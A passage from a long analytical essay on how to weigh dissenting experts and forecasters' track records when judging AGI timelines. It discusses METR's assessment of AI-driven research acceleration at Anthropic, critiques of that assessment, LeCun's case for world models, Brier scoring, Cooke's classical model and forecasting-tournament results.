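A simple head count sets w at 1/11, but the credence falls below 50% only once w exceeds about 31%. The dissenter can outweigh ten people in this sense even if he is more likely wrong than right, but the reader needs some reason to give him roughly a one-in-three chance of having seen what they missed.

### Why the existence of dissent shows almost nothing

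Marshall is a misleading model because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget those who were wrong, including other researchers who rejected the consensus on ulcers.

Suppose a field has 1,000 qualified people, each with a 2% chance of dissenting publicly when the majority is right and a 10% chance when it is wrong. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody dissents when the majority is right is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 600 million, and it is even smaller when the majority is wrong. Someone will almost certainly dissent either way, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, and the news that "a leading expert disagrees" should not change the reader's credence.

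The share of researchers who dissent is evidence about whether the majority is right. In this example, the reader should expect about 20 dissenters if the majority is right and about 100 if it is wrong. If researchers decided independently, a count near either number would settle the question. But they influence one another, and some keep quiet to protect their careers, so a real count is weaker evidence.

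The verdict of an expert the reader named in advance is also informative. That expert had a 2% chance of dissenting if the majority is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong, so their dissent divides the odds that the majority is right by 5. A reader who was 70% confident in the majority drops to about 32%. But those chances of dissenting apply only to someone who could have taken either side. If a habitual critic had a 90% chance of dissenting when the majority is right and a 95% chance when it is wrong, their dissent lowers the reader's confidence only from 70% to 69%.

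Few people choose an expert before learning the expert's opinion, but they can approximate this by choosing a group on grounds unrelated to its members' opinions. LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton said he expected AI to surpass people in 5 to 20 years, and Bengio gave a similar range. Someone who had decided to consult all three winners would have found one dissenter and two people who had recently shortened their timelines. The three opinions together are better evidence than LeCun's alone, and they give his view less support.

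### A "lone" dissenter with company

The share of experts who dissent also depends on the claim. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun agreed with the majority on that claim, so a reader who wants to side with the majority has to choose which one to follow.

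Even if the researchers who believed in scaling had already left for the companies, that alone would not easily turn a minority of sceptics into 76%. The earlier example of sorting suggests that such departures distort opinion much more in the companies than in the universities. Real numbers would differ, but in that example 150 of the 910 researchers who stayed outside the companies still expected AGI by 2030, which is 16% instead of the original 20%.

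The survey has other limits. Respondents chose to take part, and the question was about a method, so someone who expected AGI in 2029 through scaling plus two new ideas could have answered "unlikely". The survey's age is a bigger problem, because respondents answered well over a year before Astra and the systems that now help to build their successors, and some have probably changed their minds. The survey is good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among researchers in early 2025, but weak evidence of what they think now.

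### Authority and checkable reasons

A dissenting view can rest on trust in the person who holds it or on reasons that others can examine. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quotes Marcus calling the scenario *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Marcus has given reasons for his scepticism elsewhere, but he gives none in this remark, so readers can judge it only by who made it. The remark was also easy to predict from his long record of scepticism.

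A dissenter's reasons can help even readers who can't judge them. If the dissenter publishes a calculation, skilled opponents have a motive to look for mistakes in it, and readers can see whether they find any. Some checks need no technical skill, such as asking whether a study measured what a forecast is about. In November 2026, after an investigation inside Anthropic had led several forecasters to bring their dates forward, two sceptics, Karthik Tadepalli and Ramez Naam, gave reasons that can be checked in these ways.

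### What METR found at Anthropic

Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

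Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before that, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation includes unreleased Anthropic models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

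METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they can't account for how long it has lasted. Researchers still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its view changed several times during the investigation.

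Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also summarises METR's reasons for doubting its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Further automation could instead make the estimate too low.

Outsiders can't check the most important step. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According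 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Its judgment therefore deserves more trust than a company's own announcement. But readers still have to accept the 80% figure on METR's authority, which requires much the same kind of trust that people are told not to give a dissenter.

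### The forecast built on it

Five days later the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (Taking 80% of the extra speed in a 1.9-fold rate gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top experts at virtually all tasks, arrives before 2028.

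They extended the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill in choosing what to try, in a straight line and got July or September 2027. When they extended employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up, they got mid-2028. They also took their existing model of AI progress, kept only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, and got a median of February 2027.

In August, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues treat this mainly as a reason to revise the model, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR's findings are ten times as likely if the acceleration really is that large as they are if it isn't. Someone who started at 4% should then move to about 29%. Keeping only the futures that match the estimate instead treats it as nearly certain.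 However, the team's final forecasts also draw on judgment from outside the model, and its members may never have believed the 4%.

Others went further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, changed his view only slightly, because he already believed what company insiders were saying.

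### Tadepalli on the step to superintelligence

Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he later changed his mind about what follows from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, while the forecast of superintelligence also requires a second step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. People with long timelines usually doubt that step because they expect slow progress in other fields where data is scarce or success is hard to measure. METR's assessment contains no evidence about this, so it shouldn't change the mind of anyone who doubts the second step.

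A reader can check this without technical knowledge by comparing what METR measured with what the forecast predicts. But the assessment can still bear on superintelligence. The chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 is the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in time, multiplied by the chance that the rest then follows before the year ends. Suppose the news raises the first probability from 20% to 60% and leaves the second at 30%. The product triples, from 6% to 18%. For someone who puts the second at 5%, it rises from 1% to 3%. Tadepalli's argument therefore limits how far METR's findings can move a sceptic, but the size of the move depends on the second probability, which nobody has measured.

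His other objections concern how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out training compute as a cause, but Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has probably also increased the compute it uses for experiments, since experiments become more worthwhile when researchers get more done. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast.

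He also distrusts employees' reports of their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra had both used them to show that AI could explain the whole acceleration. Greenblatt's model uses a stricter measure, "serial labour acceleration". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold value as AI being as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Tadepalli had entered a value of 7 in his explainer. He now calculates that a company with such a gain would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI, which he finds absurd.

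When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a labour acceleration of about 1.3, which makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. In a survey that METR (2026) ran in May, respondents typically thought AI made them 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, which also suggests that speed is a poor measure of value. METR's own employees, who knew of research showing that people overestimate such gains, reported the smallest increase in value of any group.

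Tadepalli's explanations account for less acceleration than METR measured. If the two effects multiply, 1.24 × 1.12 gives about 1.39, which is below METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Tadepalli expects the true gain from AI to be somewhat higher than the survey implies. The survey also comes from another company and compares new AI with older AI, which was already useful. And METR saw internal data on computing power that he has not seen. But 1.39 is very close to the 1.4 that METR gets with models from all developers. His account therefore fits well if Anthropic's earlier scores made its later progress look too fast. If the 1.9 is right, much of the acceleration remains unexplained without a bigger role for AI.

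Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which has caught up on public benchmarks even though its rivals supposedly had better AI to help with their research. He admits that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind its rivals'. The example should lower a reader's estimate of AI's contribution to research only a little, because spending or imitation could also explain how DeepMind caught up.

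### Naam on benchmarks and real tasks

Naam, a technology writer, challenges the measurements. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Forecasters often extend the trend in time horizons or estimate new points on it from an index of benchmark scores. *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares those estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, AI completes real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

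The benchmark estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real horizon, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its real horizon. Naam argues that AI is therefore far less capable in real research than it appears from the charts, and that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated.

A defender of the charts could reasonably argue that the gap is smaller than it looks. METR's task lengths are the times a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's figures are specialists' times, that alone could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3. A fixed gap also matters less when growth is exponential. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, horizons on real tasks follow the same curve as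 those on benchmarks, 20 months later.

Naam's claim about growth is therefore more important, but it is based on less evidence, covering only four months at one company. Researchers also tend to give better AI harder and vaguer tasks, which can keep the measured success rate flat while the AI improves. OpenAI would have to test successive models on the same set of real tasks to separate changes in the AI from changes in the tasks.

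His criticism also applies more to the charts than to the November forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had already admitted in August that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", and they had begun to use other measures. AI can also speed up research without completing long tasks alone. A researcher who checks every answer can gain a lot from an assistant that is reliable for 16 minutes at a time, and METR was told that most of Anthropic's acceleration comes from this kind of help. But the index behind METR's 1.9 also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so Naam's doubts about benchmarks partly apply to the new forecast. His figures are a strong reason not to read a nine-hour horizon as nine hours of unsupervised research, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress.

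### LeCun's argument for world models

LeCun's dissent is older and concerns the design of the systems themselves. He set it out in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A language model produces text one piece at a time, each chosen on the basis of what came before. LeCun has argued that errors therefore accumulate. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance that an answer of n pieces stays on course is

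(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% after 100 pieces and 0.7% after 500.

In his alternative, a system turns what it observes into a compact internal description of the situation. A world model then predicts how that description will change after each possible action. The system searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to its goal, carries out the first part of that sequence, and plans again. The model predicts the description instead of the full image because most details of an image are unpredictable and irrelevant. For example, a driver needs to know where the next car will be, but not how every leaf on a roadside tree will move.

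LeCun's comparison between text and a child's eyesight supports the case for using data other than text. He assumes a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry around 2 million bytes a second. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children born blind also learn to reason about the physical world, through touch, hearing and speech.

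The argument about accumulating errors is weaker than it used to be, because it assumes that a system never notices or repairs a mistake, and current systems can check and revise their work. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that others have independently verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Every step of a long proof must be right, so the result counts against the argument. However, a mathematician took part, and mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check the result.

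LeCun's claim that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions is also hard to reconcile with Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, because its written descriptions of the games amount to at least a simple world model. But LeCun's argument is mainly about the physical world. A robot controlled by a system built around a language model would be stronger evidence against him if it learned unfamiliar household tasks with about as much practice as a person needs. Years of well-funded work on his alternative without comparable results would also count against him.

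Both tests require an agreed definition of a language model. Many current systems also learn from images and video, and if one of them passed, LeCun could say that it had become a world model. To make his claim testable, he would have to say beforehand which designs he expects to fail at which tasks.

### Speed and scale more than direction

Williams sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments establish less than many people assume. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research and so speed it up dramatically, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Responsible sceptics, as Williams calls them, accept that AI is improving rapidly and see no reason in principle why machines couldn't match human abilities. They dispute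 the predicted speed and scale, expecting slower feedback from AI to AI research, more uneven and less powerful systems, and more gradual effects. Williams knows of no conclusive argument for this position, so he thinks the sceptics have to accept that the other side might be right.

His description fits Tadepalli and Naam. Tadepalli accepts that AI is speeding up research but disputes how much, and Naam calls the real-world results impressive. LeCun fits it less well because he rejects the approach most of the industry is taking, but he too expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually.

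Almost anyone who expects AI to keep improving agrees on the direction, however, and many decisions depend on the speed. A government that has to prepare for superintelligence in 2027 needs very different plans from one that has until 2045. Williams's point does show that a dissenter's argument about speed should change forecasts for near dates more than forecasts for distant ones. Suppose a reader gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and an 85% chance by 2045, and a good argument about speed lowers these to 20% and 80%. The argument's epistemic weight is then minus 20 percentage points for the near date and minus 5 for the distant one.

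## The case for weighting people by past accuracy

Most readers won't be able to tell who is right in the dispute over METR's figures, but they can still check whose earlier forecasts were accurate. The strictest version of this view weights people only by that accuracy, regardless of their reputation or how many experts agree with them. A track record already reflects bias, copying and bad methods, so readers don't have to diagnose each one separately.

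### What a score can show

The Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, rewards people for stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that an AI system will pass some test this year. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, if the chance of an event is p and someone says q, their expected score is

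p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

No forecaster can avoid the p(1 − p) term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term is the penalty for stating a probability other than p.

A short track record mostly reflects luck. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another says 70% for a series of events that each have an 80% chance of happening. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question on average, and it is worse by 0.15 whenever an event doesn't happen. It takes about 256 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. If the second forecaster always says 50% instead, it takes about 28.

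With enough questions, the same people keep coming out ahead. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and called the top 2% of each year superforecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who years later co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the results in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). He reported that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year; if the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. Across all forecasters, he reported a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next.

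The best forecaster in the second year scored 0.14 on the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2. That equals 0.07 on the scale used here, where random guessing would have scored about 0.27. Someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time would score about the same as that forecaster.

### Cooke's classical model

The Brier score suits yes-or-no questions, but many forecasts are about quantities, such as the number of infections from a contaminated food or the year in which AGI arrives. Roger Cooke, the mathematician whose panels supplied the error correlation of 0.39 used earlier, developed a method for quantities in the 1980s. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how it works.

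An analyst gives each expert a set of test questions from the expert's own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, while Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15. For each question, the expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

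The *calibration score* shows how well an expert's results match those shares. If there are M questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the expected share, the analyst calculates

2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The result is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that someone whose stated percentiles were correct would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the true answers to ten questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across an expert's four intervals, the expert scores 0.83, the highest possible score with ten questions. If they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, six of the ten lie outside the expert's 90% range and the score is about 0.002.

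An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so Cooke added an *information score*, which compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the plausible range. For a percentage between 0 and 100, an expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles has described the flat distribution and scores 0. An expert who gives 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2. The analyst averages this score over the questions.

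Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Here are three invented experts:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.415 | 47% |
| B | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.468 | 53% |
| C | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | under 1% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence. This is typical, because calibration scores within one panel often differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores differ far less. The usual version also gives no weight to experts below a calibration cutoff, which the analyst chooses so that the pooled forecast does best on the test questions. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' distributions for the question that matters.

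Calibration scores can mislead when they are close. Hanea and Nane construct two experts who give identical answers to ten questions, except that on four of them one expert's middle value is exactly right. The more accurate expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because of the way the method assigns true values to intervals. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences, but the experts' weights depend on them. If the two experts have similar information scores, the one with the worse middle values gets about twice the weight.

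Cooke's reason for not using the Brier score is also open to question. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) imagines two people who each forecast rain on 1,000 days and use the same probabilities equally often. When one of them says 35%, it rains 35% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. When the other gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when she gives one above 50%, it always does. Cooke calls her wildly inaccurate, but her Brier score is better, at 0.08 against 0.17. Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should listen to her, although the other forecaster is safer for a reader who has to take a single stated probability at face value.

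### Whether the weights work on new questions

Weights usually look good when tested on the same questions used to calculate them. The quantities that experts are consulted about seldom become known, so researchers set aside some of the test questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and check how accurate the pooled forecast is on the ones they set aside.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the weights by hiding one question at a time and found that they beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. He compared equal weighting to an index fund that expert stock-pickers never seem able to beat. In reply, Cooke split 13 larger studies in half, used each half to set the weights for the other, and reported that they beat equal weights in 20 of 26 comparisons.

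Cooke also argued that testing his method by hiding one question at a time is unfair to it. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain why with a coin. One expert says it lands heads 80% of the time and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their average is 50%. If a researcher hides one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the pooled forecast gives the hidden toss only a 32% chance of being tails. Hiding a head causes the same error in reverse. The bias is real, but it may be smaller in an ordinary panel, where experts' errors are not usually exact opposites.

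Other researchers got mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of dividing the test questions in 62 studies and found a significant advantage. Colson and Cooke counted 26 wins in 33 newer, better-documented studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) counted the most wins, 42 in 49 studies, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins would be about two in ten million.

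These wins are measured by the product of calibration and information. On hidden questions, equal weights were slightly better calibrated, scoring 0.54 against 0.43, and Cooke's weights won because they produced narrower ranges. The benefit is smaller for someone who only wants a best estimate, because most of the improvement comes from pooling full distributions instead of best guesses. Weighting those distributions by performance instead of equally reduced the typical error by a further factor of only about 1.13, in a comparison that included the questions used to set the weights. Cooke and his co-authors also produced most of the favourable evidence, which critics continue to dispute. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies to Bolger and Rowe's critical evaluation by pointing out that they did not use the public data on how experts had performed.

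There is stronger evidence for the more modest claim that experts differ in skill. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Cooke and his co-authors randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, two or three of the 49 panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. The researchers estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

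People who do well on one set of questions tend to do well on similar ones. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that this extends to a different type of task, and they cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. Applying Cooke's method to AGI therefore requires test questions that call for the same kind of judgment as forecasting AGI does.

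### The tournament of 2022

The closest thing to such a test for AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of discussion, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Participants could win prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

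By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four concerned how well AI would do on particular tests, and AI did better than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
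| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If each of the four outcomes is scored as a yes-or-no event that happened, the experts' mean Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The experts did better on all four, but they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

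On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI could therefore come from knowledge of the field, or from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI.

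Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

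### One surprise or four

How strongly the four AI results favour the experts depends on whether they are separate pieces of evidence. If they are independent, the reader should multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65,

using the unrounded figures. A reader who started with equal confidence in the two groups would then think it 98% likely that the experts were the better guide to AI.

But the same advance in language models could have raised all the scores, and anyone who failed to foresee it would have been wrong four times for one reason. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in its analysis of a later forecasting survey that scores on different AI tests tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. If the four outcomes reflect a single surprise, the reader should use a typical ratio only once. The geometric mean of the four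 ratios is 2.8, which makes it about 74% likely that the experts are the better guide.

Whether the reader counts one surprise or four independent ones matters more than which scoring rule they use. If they weight each group in inverse proportion to its Brier score, the experts get 1.4 times the superforecasters' weight. Using a likelihood ratio for one surprise instead doubles that to 2.8. Counting four independent surprises rather than one multiplies the ratio by a further 23. Both rules favour the experts on every question, so changing the rule only changes the size of their advantage, while assuming independence makes the reader count that advantage several times.

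The earlier formula for the effective number of opinions gives a rough idea of the cases in between, with outcomes in place of forecasters. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. The last column shows the weighted average of those two forecasts:

| Treatment of the four outcomes | Ratio in favour of experts | Experts' weight | AGI by 2030 |
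|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 | 50% | 5.0% |
| One surprise | 2.8 | 74% | 6.9% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 4.4 | 82% | 7.5% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 14 | 93% | 8.4% |
| Independent | 65 | 98% | 8.9% |

Changing the weights cannot raise the average above 9%. But both groups underestimated AI in the past, which is a reason to correct both forecasts upwards as well as change the weights. The size of the correction again depends on whether the groups made one mistake or four.

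### Whether accuracy carries over to longer forecasts

Weighting people by past accuracy helps with AGI only if accuracy on short-term questions is some guide to accuracy on long-term ones. Today's records consist mostly of short-term questions, since long-term ones take years to resolve. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes this point about a newer test of AI and human forecasters in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also cautions that tournament questions are much neater than most real ones.

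The 2022 tournament's organisers compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate participants held much the same range of views about those risks, so giving the accurate ones more weight would hardly have changed the combined forecast. Short-run skill may still be useful over longer periods, but nobody knows yet whose long-run forecasts are right. The next set of questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030, when researchers will be able to compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight for the first time.

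The AI Digest, a newsletter and website about AI, ran a more direct test. It asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and also when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half expected this by 2030. On the questions about AI tests, where higher scores are better, people who expected it by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had a mean of +0.059. Individual scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

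Epoch AI explains that someone can expect AI to improve quickly on tests and still expect AGI much later, if they think the tests measure progress towards it poorly. It gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagreed about timelines largely for this reason. When two camps make the same short-run predictions, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the accuracy of those predictions gives no reason to favour either camp. The survey also included few real sceptics. Respondents were recruited mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and X account, and 90% of them expected machines to reach that level by 2040.

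Accuracy didn't fully carry over even from one part of the survey to another. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Some respondents also gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time. They did so 87% of the time for a test of machine-learning research and 58% of the time for revenue. In Cooke's terms, the group was a little too cautious on the first question and badly overconfident on the second. If skill at predicting test scores doesn't extend to revenue within a single year, there is reason to be wary of assuming it extends to the date of AGI.

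### What a weak guide is worth

A defender of track records can reply that the reader has to weight people somehow, and that weighting everyone equally means ignoring past accuracy, which should count for something even if it is a weak guide. Nobody has shown that fame or a senior job predicts accuracy about AGI either, and track records have at least been shown to predict accuracy on other questions.

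The size of the adjustment should reflect how weak the guide is. Suppose a reader treats the four AI outcomes as one surprise and sees a 25% chance that accuracy on such questions carries over to AGI. The experts' weight is then

0.25 × 74% + 0.75 × 50% = 56%,

and the pooled chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 5.0% to 5.5%. That is a fair return on four correlated outcomes, and much less than "the experts beat the superforecasters on AI" would suggest.

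Records of past accuracy can also be useful without ranking people. If three-quarters of experts fail a calibration test on questions from their own field, a reader has reason to distrust the exact percentages in anyone's timeline, including those from forecasters who have never been tested.

A reader who counted only measured performance would have to ignore LeCun, Marcus and Hassabis, who seldom attach probabilities to their predictions, and rely on people who fill in surveys. It makes more sense to treat an unscored person as average for their group and adjust that assessment as evidence comes in. The adjustment should usually be slow, because it takes 256 questions to distinguish two fairly similar forecasters.

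Better test questions would show sooner whose forecasts are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One side put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the other at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. The same approach could work for timelines. One question could be about AI progress in a field where data is scarce, which is where Tadepalli expects the delay. If people with short timelines gave some result a 70% chance and people with long timelines gave it 20%, seeing that result would favour short timelines by 3.5 to 1, and not seeing it would favour long timelines by about 2.7 to 1 (0.8 / 0.3).

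## What financial and professional interests do to a forecast

Before a forecast can be checked, many readers judge it by asking what the forecaster gains if people believe it. AI company leaders gain from short timelines, and LeCun gains if language models fall short. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, but they do make people more likely to endorse a wrong forecast that benefits them.

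### Why interest lowers the weight of a statement without refuting it

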